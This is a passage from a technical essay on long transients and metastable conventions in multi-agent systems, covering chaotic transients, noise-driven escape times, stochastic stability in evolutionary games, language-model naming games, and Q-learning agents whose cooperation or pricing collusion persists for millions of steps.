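where τ is the average lifetime. Such a lifetime is *memoryless*, meaning that the time already elapsed has no bearing on the time left. If τ is 1,000 rounds, half of all runs end within 693 rounds, but a run that has already lasted 5,000 rounds can still expect another 1,000. Watching many runs gives a good estimate of τ. Even a perfect estimate, however, can't predict when a particular run will end.

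The average duration of some chaotic transients is proportional to exp(k/d^γ), where d is the distance past the threshold at which permanent chaos becomes temporary, and k and γ are positive constants. If both constants are 1, reducing d from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the exponential from about 22,000 to about 485 million.

Size can have the same effect in systems whose parts interact mainly with their neighbours. Physicists including Crutchfield and Kaneko, and later Tél and Lai, studied these transients in spatially extended systems. According to Morozov and colleagues, the average lifetime of a chaotic transient in a chain of N coupled units grows as a power of N when the coupling is weaker and exponentially when it is stronger. If it grows as exp(0.1N), doubling the chain from 100 units to 200 again raises the lifetime from about 22,000 to 485 million. The chaos subsides gradually under weaker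 coupling, which gives an observable trend, but under stronger coupling its averages stay constant until it ends abruptly.

If populations of AI agents behaved like the strongly coupled chains, we could learn almost nothing about a deployment of 1,000 agents from a test with 100. The evidence from language models so far suggests otherwise, since the consensus times reported by Flint and colleagues grew no faster than logarithmically with population size. The slowest case comes from *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models*, where 20 agents naming ten objects took about 285 times as long as the fastest configuration. Times were also less predictable in larger populations. But agreement rose along an S-shaped curve, so an observer could have seen that the population had not yet settled.

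Simple learning rules can produce chaos. *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a large population of agents that repeatedly choose between two routes, each of which gets slower as more agents take it. It shows that infinitely many starting points have trajectories that keep approaching one another and separating again. Those starting points could be a negligible share of all possible ones, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out that a typical run is chaotic for a while and then settles into a cycle.

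### Waiting for enough errors at once

The average time before random errors end a metastable regime grows as exp(barrier/noise), where the barrier measures how far the errors must push the system against its own tendency.

The naming game with errors shows how steep this law is. Suppose 24 simple agents follow the logit dynamics and all use Q, and an agent surrounded by Q-users picks M by mistake 2% of the time. If 24 reconsiderations count as one round, the population takes about 25,000 rounds on average to reach all-M. With a 1% error rate, it takes about 1.3 million. With 48 agents and a 2% error rate, it takes about 35 million, because more agents have to err before M becomes the better choice. A larger population can therefore keep a bad convention far longer, even if it reached that convention just as quickly.

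These waits are also close to memoryless. Hastings, Abbott and colleagues (2021) explain in *Effects of stochasticity on the length and behaviour of ecological transients* that the time noise takes to push a system from one stable state to another typically has an exponential distribution. Thirty rounds of unbroken consensus are therefore compatible with all three averages.

Real agents can abandon a name much sooner than the calculation above predicts, as the Llama populations did with the weaker of two names. The calculation assumes that agents treat the two names alike, but a bias towards one name lowers or removes the barrier to leaving the other.

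Farid tested the exponential law directly, but in single models. GPT-2 and Pythia, two older and fairly small language models, sometimes fall into loops of repeated words. The barrier is the gap between the model's score for the repeated token and its score for the best alternative. The noise is the sampling temperature T, which controls how often the model picks a token other than its top choice. If the chance of leaving the loop at each token is about exp(−gap/T), the model will probably leave within N tokens once T exceeds gap/ln N. For a gap of 5, that threshold is 1.09 with 100 tokens and 0.54 with 10,000.

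Farid also found that the barrier deepens as the repetition continues, then levels off. Until it levels off, the loop isn't memoryless, because the longer it has lasted, the harder it is to leave. Something similar could happen to agents as their memory fills with evidence that a convention works. In the naming game this effect would stop after five interactions, when the memory is full, but an agent with an archive that keeps growing might become less and less likely to deviate.

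It isn't clear what the barrier would be for a whole population of language models. *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (2025) estimates a potential, which assigns each state a height and so defines barriers between states, but it does this only for single agents. In one task, which was to generate words, two models reached "ATTITUDE" within one or two steps from any starting word. A population's state includes every agent's memory, and nothing guarantees that heights estimated for single agents can be combined into a potential for the group.

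### When noise prolongs a transient

Noise tends to shorten a crawl-by, because random pushes move the system away from the saddle. It has much less effect on the time spent near a ghost. In simulations by Koch and colleagues, that time stayed constant while the noise grew a hundredfold, and it halved only when the noise reached about 0.1.

Noise can also create a long transient. Hastings and colleagues simulated a population with two stable sizes. At a noise level of 0.1, the population stayed near the stable size where it started. At 0.6, it stayed near one size for a long time and then jumped to the other. At 5, it wandered over the whole range without settling near either size. In other models, random disturbances keep restarting an oscillation that would otherwise die out, so it continues indefinitely.

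Repeated disturbances can hold a system in a state where it would never stay by itself. Regular harvests keep a fish stock well below its natural level because each one removes the growth since the last. In temperate lakes, each winter resets the plankton before the community can reach equilibrium, which helps many competing species coexist. An operator who clears the agents' memories every night may unintentionally have the same effect. The agents would look stable while the clearing continued and might begin to drift when it stopped.

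### Which mechanisms could matter for AI agents

The laws differ in how special the conditions must be to produce a long transient. The table shows the change needed to make each transient in the numerical examples above 100 times longer.

| Mechanism | Change that makes it 100 times longer | Possible counterpart among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost | 10,000 times closer to the threshold | A convention that a model update has just undermined |
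| Crawl-by | A departure rate 100 times lower, or a start 10²⁹⁷ times closer | A nearly even split between two conventions |
| Slow variable | A slow part that moves 100 times more slowly | Weights, membership or long-term memory |
| Chaotic saddle | A distance past the threshold of 0.068 instead of 0.1 | Simple learners that overshoot |
| Chain with strong coupling | 146 units instead of 100 | Agents that deal only with their neighbours |
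| Noise-driven escape | An error rate of 0.9% instead of 2% | An established convention |

A very long ghost requires an unlikely coincidence unless something holds the population near a threshold, and a very long crawl-by requires an extremely slow departure. Under the exponential laws, ordinary differences in error rate or population size are enough to produce long transients. Slow variables can also produce them without a coincidence, because developers deliberately keep weights constant between updates. The case for long transients among AI agents therefore rests mainly on noise, population size and slow variables.

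There is little direct evidence that apparent stability can be a long transient. The Llama populations that abandoned the weaker name are the closest example, since they began in full agreement and changed while their conditions stayed the same. But the experimenters had imposed that agreement, so the change doesn't show that a population would adopt the weaker name on its own and keep it for a long time before dropping it. None of the language-model experiments described so far combines a long settled phase, a later shift under constant conditions and an identified mechanism. The evidence is stronger for simple reinforcement learners, some of which cooperate for a very long time before cooperation breaks down.

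The view can also be applied too broadly. Hastings and colleagues concede that any finite population with random births and deaths will eventually die out, so strictly speaking every population is in a transient. They set such cases aside when extinction is too remote to matter. The same restraint makes sense for AI agents, because the claim that a convention "might be a transient" is of little use without a mechanism and at least a rough estimate of how long it would last.

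Language-model populations are better suited to such a test than most ecosystems, because *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* already gives equations for the share of agents in each memory state, as do Flint and colleagues. Researchers could search these equations for ghosts and saddles. Koch and Nandan have published software that does part of this search. It follows a simulated run, finds the points where the run moves most slowly and checks that the run later leaves them. It then checks whether a local growth rate turns from negative to positive as the run passes through. In their tests, this change of sign occurred at ghosts but not at saddles or in slow-fast systems.

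Koch and Nandan haven't proved that the change of sign always marks a ghost, noise can obscure it, and the software can't detect the ghosts of cycles or chaotic attractors. The naming game also has 1,365 memory states, which give it over a hundred times as many variables as the 12-gene network. Even a successful search would apply only to infinitely large populations. To find out how long a finite group takes to escape a convention through errors, researchers would have to keep simulating after the agents agree.

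## How long evolving populations take to change conventions

Economists have calculated escape times like these since the early 1990s, for agents much simpler than language models. In *evolutionary game dynamics*, a population of agents plays the same game repeatedly. From time to time, each agent switches to whatever works best against what the others are doing now, without trying to predict what they will do next. With a small probability ε, it does something else, by mistake or as an experiment.

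In a simple game, two agents get 2 points each if both play A, 1 point each if both play B, and nothing if they differ. When a share *x* of the population plays A, A earns 2*x* points on average and B earns 1 − *x*, so A earns more once *x* exceeds one third. Suppose 20 agents all play B, and in every round each responds to the shares in the previous round. If six agents play A by mistake in the same round, A's share is 30% and the population goes back to B, but if seven do, the share is 35% and nearly everyone plays A in the next round.

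### The convention that wins in the long run

Once everyone plays A, 14 agents must err together to bring B back. When errors are rare, the chance of seven in one round is roughly proportional to ε⁷ and the chance of 14 to ε¹⁴. As ε shrinks, the share of time that the population spends at all-A therefore approaches 100%. All-A is the *stochastically stable state*, meaning a state that still carries probability in the very long run as random errors become rare. Jaleel and Shamma (2018), in *Path to Stochastic Stability*, write the condition for a state s as

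lim π_ε(s) > 0 as ε → 0,

where π_ε(s) is the share of time spent in that state over an endless run. The same test applies to Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which exploration supplies the errors.

Foster and Young set out the idea in 1990. In 1993, Kandori, Mailath and Rob applied it to populations in which anyone can meet anyone. The same year, Young applied it to populations divided into roles, such as buyers and sellers, whose members see only a sample of past play. The idea appealed to economists because all-A and all-B are both equilibria, and standard game theory gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

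*Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) reports that both of the 1993 models select the *risk-dominant* convention, which is the best choice against an opponent who is equally likely to play either action. This convention need not have the highest payoff. In one of Weidenholzer's examples, two A-players get 3 points each and two B-players get 4 each, but when an A-player meets a B-player, the A-player gets 2 and the B-player gets nothing. Everyone would be better off if they all played B. But against an opponent who plays each action half the time, A earns 2.5 points on average and B earns only 2, so the models select all-A in the long run.

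### How far away the long run is

The theory identifies the winner but not the date of its victory. The date depends on a *hitting time*, the number of steps until a random process first reaches a given state. In the 2-1-0 game, the average wait for A to take over is about one divided by the chance that enough agents err in the same round:

| Agents | Errors needed in one round | Average wait at a 10% error rate | Average wait at a 1% error rate |
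|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 420 rounds | 1.4 billion rounds |
| 200 | 67 | 6.6 × 10¹⁸ rounds | 2.6 × 10⁸⁰ rounds |

At one round per minute, 420 rounds take seven hours and 1.4 billion take about 2,700 years. With 200 agents, even the shorter wait is about 900 times the age of the universe.

A lower error rate makes the population favor convention A more strongly in the long run, but it also delays the switch to A. With 20 agents and a 10% error rate, all-A lasts about 11 million times as long as all-B. At 1%, it lasts about 190 trillion times as long, but A takes 3.4 million times longer to arrive than at 10%. More reliable agents would therefore be much slower to abandon a bad convention.

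Kandori, Mailath and Rob recognized this problem and gave the QWERTY keyboard as an example. Many people consider it inefficient, but it has so many users that independent mistakes won't displace it in any reasonable time. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that when people in a large population meet at random, history largely determines what they do. Seven committed agents, like those in the naming-game experiments, would end the 20-agent wait almost at once, because they don't have to arrive at the same choice by chance.

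Populations with the same long-run behaviour can also reach it by very different routes. Jaleel and Shamma compare the logit rule, under which an agent compares all its actions, with a "Metropolis" rule, under which it tries one alternative at random and always accepts it if it is worth at least as much as the current action. Suppose an agent's current action is worth 0 and the alternatives are worth 4 and 5. A logit agent with a low error rate almost always moves to the action worth 5, whereas a Metropolis agent moves to the one worth 4 if it tries that first, and from there the population may reach states that logit agents hardly ever visit. They show that when a group of states traps both kinds of agent, the barrier to leaving is smaller under the Metropolis rule, even though that rule requires less information.

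### When errors can build up

Requiring all seven errors to fall in the same round may seem too strict. If agents reconsider one at a time, an error lasts until that agent's next turn, and others can join it. Let u_i be the chance that the next reconsideration raises the number of A-players from i to i + 1, and d_i the chance that it lowers the number to i − 1. The expected number of reconsiderations needed to get from i to i + 1 is

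h_i = (1 + d_i · h_{i−1}) / u_i, starting from h₀ = 1/u₀.

The h_{i−1} term accounts for the time the population needs to make up each step back. Adding h₀ through h₁₀ gives the average wait until most of the 20 agents play A. If 20 reconsiderations count as one round, this wait is about 120 rounds at a 10% error rate and 220 million at 1%. With 200 agents and a 10% error rate, the wait for a majority is about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ rounds. Gradual errors shorten these waits by a factor of 3 to 35, but the waits still increase very rapidly as the population grows.

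Biologists use similar arithmetic for the *fixation time*, the average time until one strategy has replaced all others in a finite population. Antal and Scheuring, and Altrock and Traulsen, are among those who have studied it. Here agents copy one another and never err, so a strategy that dies out can't return. The answer depends on which strategy earns more:

- If both always earn the same, chance decides, and N evenly divided agents need about 0.69N rounds, or 139 rounds for 200 agents.
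- If the more common strategy earns more, as in a coordination game, an even split resolves much faster, in a time that grows roughly with the logarithm of N.
- If the rarer strategy earns more, the mixture keeps restoring itself, and the time grows exponentially with N.

As *Evolutionary game dynamics in inhomogeneous populations* points out, a model may be of limited interest if the mean fixation time becomes very large.

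### The winner depends on the errors

Which convention prevails in the long run depends on how likely each error is, as well as on how many errors a switch requires. Weidenholzer illustrates this objection, made by Bergin and Lipman, with 101 agents who need 40 errors to move from B to A and 60 to move back. If all errors are equally likely, A prevails. But if A-players err with probability ε and B-players with probability ε², the 40 errors have a combined probability of about ε⁸⁰ and the 60 errors about ε⁶⁰. The move to B is then more likely, so B prevails.

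Language models make uneven errors of this kind. In Ashery and colleagues' naming game, Llama-3.1-70B agents were more likely to abandon the name Q after a success than the name M, so counting errors as if they were equally likely could lead to a wrong prediction of which convention prevails.

Kim and Wong raised a different objection. They added a third action, C, which nobody would choose on purpose because it is worse than A and B whatever the others do. C also hurts A-players more than B-players. If the harm is large enough, a single agent that plays C by mistake makes B the better choice for everyone else. One error is then enough to move the population away from all-A, and the long-run prediction reverses. This matters for language-model agents, which can take far more actions than the two or three in a typical model.

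### Change that spreads between neighbours

The long waits above arise because every agent responds to the whole population. Ellison instead placed agents on a ring, where each interacts only with its nearest neighbours. In the 2-1-0 game with one neighbour on each side, an agent prefers A if at least one neighbour plays it. If an agent plays A by mistake and a neighbour reconsiders before that agent does, the neighbour also switches to A. Each then has a neighbour playing A, so both keep playing it, and the agents next to them switch in turn.

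Such pairs form all around the ring in parallel, so a larger ring doesn't take longer. If the error rate is 1% and agents reconsider one at a time, a rough calculation suggests that most agents will play A after about ten rounds, whether the ring has 200 agents or 200,000. In the fully mixed population of 200, the wait was around 10⁸⁰ rounds.

If each agent has k neighbours on either side, Weidenholzer reports that the wait grows no faster than ε^(−k) as the error rate ε falls. This bound doesn't depend on population size, but the wait is still long when neighbourhoods are large. Small neighbourhoods also answer the objections about errors if the population is large enough, because the number of errors needed to start the spread of the risk-dominant convention is fixed, while the number needed to dislodge it grows with the population.

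Long-distance links slow this process down. Montanari and Saberi found that conventions change quickly in clustered networks and slowly in well-connected ones, the opposite of what happens with diseases. One contact is enough to catch a disease, but an agent changes convention only when enough of its contacts have. *Fast convergence in evolutionary models* (Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof, 2016) studies a mixed case in which each agent responds to two neighbours on a ring and two agents chosen at random. In the 2-1-0 game, an agent needs to see two A-players among these four to choose A, and without errors isolated clusters of A-players tend to shrink. When the error rate ε is above 6.5%, however, A's share passes 1 − 1.5ε (about 90% at ε = 6.5% and 85% at ε = 10%) in a time that stays bounded as the population grows.

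### Change through intermediate conventions

A large change can also happen in steps. Ellison (2000) introduced two numbers to describe this in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability...*. The *radius* of a convention is the smallest number of errors that can move the population out of its basin of attraction. The *coradius* is the number of errors needed to reach the convention from the least favourable starting state. In the 20-agent game, all-A has a radius of 14 and a coradius of 7.

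Suppose now that there is an intermediate convention, C. Four errors take the population from B to C, four more take it from C to A, and no smaller number dislodges C. The route through C needs eight errors in total, one more than the direct route, but the population can wait at C for the second four. Ellison's *modified coradius* therefore subtracts the radius of each intermediate convention on the route, which here gives 4 + 4 − 4 = 4. If a convention's radius exceeds its modified coradius CR\*, it wins in the long run, and the expected wait for it grows no faster than

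ε^(−CR\*).

At a 1% error rate, a viable intermediate step can reduce the wait from about 10¹⁴ rounds to about 10⁸. Ellison illustrated this with a mouse evolving into a bat, which happens much faster if a mouse with a flap of skin can survive. AI agents might replace a message format in this way if some intermediate format worked tolerably well with both the old one and the new.

Counting errors is enough only when all errors are about equally likely. *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Norman, 2003) treats the general case as a route-finding problem. If each transition with probability p has length −log p, the most likely escape route is the shortest path, which a standard algorithm can find. The algorithm's running time grows with the square of the number of states. The 24 agents of the naming game, each with 1,365 possible memories, have more than 10⁵¹ joint states,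 so researchers would have to simplify the problem before using it.

### When the wait stays short in large populations

Change can be fast even when everyone responds to everyone, provided that errors are frequent enough. Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, call selection "fast" if the expected number of reconsiderations per agent, before most of the population has switched, stays below some limit however large the population is. Their agents follow the logit rule, under which costly errors are rarer than cheap ones. In a very large population playing the 2-1-0 game, the share of A-players then changes at the rate

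dx/dt = 1 / (1 + e^(β(1 − 3x))) − x.

At first, a few agents play A by mistake. This slightly reduces the disadvantage of playing A, so more agents choose it. At low error rates, the process stalls at a small share of A-players, and a finite population gets past that point only through a rare coincidence. At higher error rates, the process doesn't stall, because the attractor near all-B no longer exists.

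If A pays 1 + α and B pays 1, Kreindler and Young prove that selection is fast whenever

α > (e^(β−1) + 4 − e)/β − 2,

for β above 2. For β of 2 or less, which means an error rate of at least 12% at all-B, any positive gain is enough. In the 2-1-0 game α is 1, and solving the equation above numerically puts the exact boundary at an error rate of 4.3%. At 5%, a very large population needs about 13 rounds to reach a majority for A. At 4.4% it needs about 32, and below the boundary the wait grows exponentially with the number of agents.

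The slowdown just above the boundary is a ghost of the vanished attractor. Kreindler and Young find that the wait there grows as the inverse square root of the distance to the boundary, as ghost theory predicts. In simulations with error rates of about 5%, they report waits of 20 to 50 reconsiderations per agent.

If each agent in a large population has its own fixed preferences, drawn from a suitable distribution, the population behaves as if its agents were identical but made mistakes. A population built from several language models might therefore leave a poor convention sooner than one built from copies of a single model, but only if the models' preferences differ in the right way.

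The time a population takes to change conventions depends on what agents can see as well as how often they err. Suppose each agent errs at a constant 10% rate but looks at five randomly chosen agents instead of the whole population. It prefers A if at least two of the five play A, which some agents will see by chance even when A is rare. A very large population then reaches a majority for A in about four rounds, whereas 200 agents who all knew the true shares would need more than 10¹⁷ rounds. *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026) restates Kreindler and Young's general result that, for samples of k ≥ 3 agents, selection is fast at any constant positive noise level if α exceeds k − 2. This is because a single A-player in the sample then makes A the better choice.

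For the 2-1-0 game, the boundaries are as follows:

| What an agent responds to | Type of error | Error rate above which the wait stays bounded |
|---|---|---|
| The whole population | Constant | 33% |
| The whole population | Rarer when costlier | 4.3% at all-B |
| Five random agents | Constant | About 3% |
| Two neighbours and two random agents | Constant | 6.5% or less |
| Two random agents | Constant | 0% |
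| Two neighbours on a ring | Constant | 0% |

These figures assume that the pattern of contacts is known. In *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2019) derive an upper bound on the wait that doesn't depend on the network's structure. This is useful because links constantly form and break in practice.

Language-model agents with short memories resemble agents that see small samples, although their samples overlap from one decision to the next. The equation of Flint and colleagues offers a way to tell whether such populations will change conventions quickly or slowly. If consensus on a word is unstable in the equation, even a large population should abandon it fairly soon, but if it is stable, the wait for random errors to end it should grow exponentially with the number of agents. A developer could check stability from one model's choice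 probabilities, without running a large population. The check is less informative for small groups, which can abandon even a stable convention quickly, as the 20 agents with a 10% error rate do.

### What can be predicted in the meantime

The stochastically stable state is a useful forecast only after the *mixing time*, the number of steps until a random process's starting point has almost no effect on its likely state. The metastable distributions of Auletta and colleagues describe what a population does before then.

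In the 20-agent game with a 10% error rate, the number of A-players before the population switches to A follows a binomial distribution with a mean of two, and it exceeds five in about 1% of rounds. This distribution is (0.1, 44)-metastable because the chance that A has taken over stays below 10% for about 44 rounds. At a 1% error rate, the corresponding distribution holds to the same accuracy for about 150 million rounds.

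Auletta and colleagues also study how long a population takes to get close to such a distribution from a given start, which they call the *pseudo-mixing time*. If everyone interacts with everyone and neither action is better, a population with a large enough initial majority gets there in a number of steps that grows only as a power of its size. For suitable error rates, it then stays there for a time that grows faster than any power of its size. Its behaviour over that period can be predicted from little more than which action had the initial majority.

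On a ring where neither action is better, the population approaches unanimity, and the chance that it settles on A is nearly equal to the share of agents that started with A. If 30 of 100 agents start with A, the population settles on A about 30% of the time. If A is the better action, a fixed number of initial A-players is enough to bring that chance close to 100%, however large the ring is.

A population can have a metastable distribution without staying in any particular state. In another of their examples, the population quickly leaves every small set of states, yet how often it visits each set stays steady for a long time. An observer who looks only for a fixed pattern of choices would miss such a regime.

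## Reinforcement learners that cooperate or collude for millions of steps

The agents in the evolutionary models can calculate what each action would earn them, given what they have seen others do. Reinforcement learners have to find this out by trying actions, and they usually correct their estimate of an action's value only when they take it. A wrong estimate of an action the learner avoids can therefore last for a very long time, as can any behaviour that depends on that estimate.

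### One step of Q-learning

In *Q-learning*, which Watkins proposed in 1989, the agent stores a number Q(a) for each action *a*. This is its estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes that action now and the best-rated action from then on. When it takes action *a* and receives a reward *r*, it changes the estimate to

Q(a) + α · (r + γ · max Q − Q(a)),

where max Q is the highest of its current estimates. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward in the next step counts compared with the same reward now.

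In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 points and the other gets nothing. An agent gets more points by defecting whatever the other agent does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.01, the discount factor is 0.8, and an agent rates cooperating at 10 and defecting at 8. If both agents cooperate, this agent receives 3 points. It calculates from this round that cooperating is worth 3 + 0.8 × 10 = 11, and moves its estimate 1% of the way from 10 to 11, to 10.01. Its estimate for defecting stays at 8 because it did not defect. If both agents kept cooperating, the estimate for cooperating would approach 15, where it would stop changing because 3 + 0.8 × 15 = 15.

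The agent also needs a rule for choosing actions. The *Boltzmann* rule is the logit rule with estimates in place of payoffs and 1/T in place of β, so a higher temperature T means more exploration. At T = 1, the agent in the example, which rates cooperating 2 points above defecting, cooperates 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 88% of the time. Under the other common rule, *ε-greedy*, the agent picks at random among all actions with probability ε and otherwise takes its best-rated action.

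### Two million steps of cooperation

In *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) had two Q-learners play this game with a learning rate of 0.01, a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.8. The agents did not remember earlier rounds, so neither could punish the other for defecting.

In one run, the agents began by cooperating 50% and 48% of the time. Within a few hundred steps they settled into a lopsided pattern, in which one almost always defected and the other cooperated about a quarter of the time. After about 70,000 steps this pattern broke down, and the agents oscillated from then on. In another run, they began by cooperating 90% and 70% of the time and soon cooperated almost always. This lasted about two million steps before cooperation collapsed into the same lopsided pattern and, later, the same oscillation. These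 are single runs of a random process, and the timing varies from run to run.

The cause is an estimate that the agents rarely correct. During mutual cooperation, each agent rates cooperating at about 15. Defecting against a cooperator is worth 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17, so an agent with accurate estimates would mostly defect. But the estimate for defecting started near zero, and the agents almost stopped defecting before it could rise far. If the gap between the two estimates is *g*, an agent defects about once in e^g steps, and each defection moves the estimate only 1% of the way towards 17. As long as the other agent keeps cooperating, closing the gap takes roughly e^g / (α(g + 2)) steps:

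| Gap between the estimates | Chance of defecting in one step | Steps until the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 150 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 200,000 |
| 12.4 | 1 in 240,000 | 1.8 million |
| 15.7 | 1 in 6.6 million | 40 million |

Goll and colleagues also give a deterministic version of the algorithm, which replaces each random update with its average. When its equations start from 90% and 70%, the second agent's gap reaches about 12.4. This gives a wait of 1.8 million steps, close to the two million in the actual run. If both agents start at 90%, the gap reaches about 15.7. The preprint gives the length of that run as 40 million steps in one place and four billion in another, and the equations support 40 million.

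The estimate for defecting is a slow variable, like the foliage that eventually sets off a budworm outbreak, but how fast it changes depends on the agents' own behaviour. The more strongly an agent prefers cooperating, the more slowly it learns that defecting brings a higher reward. The agents' choices barely changed for two million steps while their estimate for defecting climbed, so Goll and colleagues recommend examining all the variables of a learning system.

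The long cooperative phase did not appear when the experimenters started the agents' estimates around 25, the highest total reward possible. Every action then turns out worse than its estimate, so the agents keep trying both actions and correct both estimates. An ε-greedy choice rule would greatly shorten the phase. With ε at 0.1, an agent defects at least once in 20 steps on average, however large the gap between its estimates, and needs about 200 defections to close a gap of 12.4. That would take around 4,000 steps instead of 1.8 million.

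Earlier mathematical models did not reproduce the long phase because their agents update every estimate at every step. They predicted that both agents would settle within a few hundred steps and then cooperate about 23% of the time. The models accurately describe agents that collect thousands of rounds of experience before each update, because such a batch usually contains both actions, but they fail for agents that learn after every round.

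Larger groups of learners can also appear settled before they are. Meylahn (2025), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in the All-or-Nothing Public Goods game on Networks*, simulated agents that learn whether to trust their neighbours to contribute to a shared project. On complex networks, areas of trusting and distrusting agents could seem to stabilise side by side before all the agents came to hold the same beliefs and take the same action.

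### Why the agents end up oscillating

Cooperating about 23% of the time is a fixed point for two Q-learners in this game, whatever the discount factor. If both agents behave that way and their estimates are accurate, they continue to do so. The discount factor determines whether they return to this point after a disturbance. At a temperature of 1, Goll and colleagues find that they return when the discount factor is below about 0.75. Near 0.75, the fixed point becomes unstable and a stable cycle appears around it (a *Neimark–Sacker bifurcation*). At 0.8, even a tiny difference between the agents sends them into the cycle.

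The cycle arises because each agent adapts to behaviour that the other has already begun to change. In the lopsided pattern, agent 2 almost always defects, so its estimate for cooperating rises very slowly. When that estimate catches up, agent 2 begins to cooperate more, which raises agent 1's rewards. Agent 1 mostly defects, so the higher rewards mostly raise its estimate for defecting, and it nearly stops cooperating. Agent 2 then earns less, so its estimate for defecting, which it updates often, falls towards its estimate for cooperating, and it cooperates even more. The agents have now swapped roles, and the process starts again with a shorter period.

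The discount factor therefore affects both the transient and the final state. A higher discount factor raises the estimates that agents can reach, which allows larger gaps and longer waits. With a discount factor of 0.97, mutual cooperation in the deterministic model lasted longer than a computer could feasibly simulate, although it was still not a fixed point.

Each agent earns 3 points a round by cooperating, compared with about 1.6 at the fixed point, so these agents did better during the transient than they would have by settling there. But when the agents are competing firms and cooperating means keeping prices high, outsiders are worse off during the transient than they would be at the fixed point.

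### Pricing algorithms that stop changing

Pricing is useful for testing whether a settled pattern is an end state, because economists can calculate what firms would charge under full competition and under monopoly. They can also check whether a firm could have earned more by undercutting its rival.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that sold similar products and set prices by Q-learning. Each firm chose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. Its algorithm based each choice on both firms' prices from the previous period, so it had 225 possible states and 3,375 values to estimate. The discount factor was 0.95. The algorithms had no instructions to collude and could not communicate.

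The algorithms explored with probability e^(−βt) in period *t*, so they chose prices at random at first and did so less often over time. The experimenters tried 10,000 combinations of β and the learning rate, with 1,000 sessions for each. They counted a session as converged once neither firm's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods, and they stopped any session that had not converged after a billion periods.

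Nearly all sessions converged, after about 400,000 periods when there was little exploration and several million when there was a lot. In the middle of the range, with β at 10⁻⁵, the average was 850,000. These times mostly reflect how quickly the experimenters let exploration fade. By the formula, an algorithm with β at 10⁻⁵ still chooses at random 37% of the time after 100,000 periods, but only 0.02% after 850,000. Prices began to rise long before the sessions converged.

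At convergence, the firms' profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, 64% of sessions ended with constant prices, 24% with prices alternating between two states, and the rest with longer cycles.

A rule requiring 100,000 unchanged periods can't by itself distinguish an end state from a transient. The cooperating agents of Goll and colleagues would have passed it, since their preferred action stayed the same for about two million steps. Calvano and colleagues also used a stronger test, in which they held one firm's final strategy constant and calculated the other's best response. In about half of the sessions in the setting they examined most closely, both firms were already playing best responses to each other along the path that prices actually took. On average across all sessions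 in that setting, a firm could have gained only about 0.2% by switching. Goll's cooperators fail this test because either could have raised its reward from 3 to 5 without being punished.

The firms also behaved as expected if the threat of punishment sustained collusion. When one firm cut its price, the other lowered its own for a while, and then both gradually returned to the old level. When the discount factor was only 0.35, so that future punishment mattered little, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%. Firms without memory, which can't punish, earned only slightly more than the coarse price grid alone would produce.

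### Why learners without memory can still charge high prices

High prices have also appeared in other simulations where the learners had no memory. Waltman and Kaymak, whose work Calvano and colleagues discuss, found that firms without memory or foresight cut their output even further than firms with both. Something other than punishment must therefore explain these high prices.

Xu and Zhao (2026), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, studied two memoryless learners acting as firms in games where the firm with the lower price wins the whole market and firms with equal prices share it. Without exploration, the firms can stay at any shared price forever. Each has an accurate estimate for the price it charges and lower estimates for all other prices. It never tries those prices, so it never corrects its estimates for them.

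If the firms keep exploring under a rule like ε-greedy, the competitive price is the only stochastically stable outcome. A single deviation can move the firms from any higher shared price to a resting state closer to the competitive one, but leaving the competitive state takes two simultaneous deviations.

When a firm tries a slightly lower price, it wins the market and raises its estimate for that price. Its rival loses all its sales, lowers its estimate for the old price and eventually undercuts in turn. If nothing interrupted this process, prices would fall steadily and probably soon reach the competitive level.

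Exploration interrupts it by inflating the estimates for low prices. Suppose a firm has a discount factor of 0.9 and earns 0.5 per period at the shared price, so it values that price at 5. If it then tries a very low price that earns only 0.1, the update rule moves the estimate for that price towards 0.1 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.6. This is a fair value for charging the low price once and then returning to the shared price, but charging the low price permanently would be worth only 1.

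During a later price war, the firm may choose that low price because its estimate is the highest one left. It wins the market but earns very little, so the estimate keeps falling. Both firms then jump back to higher prices. If they happen to choose the same high price while neither is exploring, they can stay there until the next deviation.

A firm abandons a price only after its estimate for that price has fallen, so each price war removes some of the inflation in the estimates, even when prices end up where they began. Further exploration restores some of that inflation. Xu and Zhao therefore compare the process to a random walk, in which each deviation may take the firms a step closer to the competitive state, a step further away or nowhere. An experiment supports this explanation: when at least one firm was prevented from trying unprofitable prices, the firms reached the competitive price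 in a manageable time.

### How many deviations it takes

Let *L* be the number of steps from the starting point to the competitive state, *p* the chance that a deviation moves the firms one step forward, and *q* the chance that it moves them one step back. The firms can't move back beyond the starting point. If *p* and *q* differ, the expected number of deviations before they reach the competitive state is

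H = L/(p − q) + (q/(p − q)²) · ((q/p)^L − 1),

and if they are equal it is L(L + 1)/(2p). The same recursion that gave the waits in the 20-agent coordination game leads to this formula when the chances are constant.

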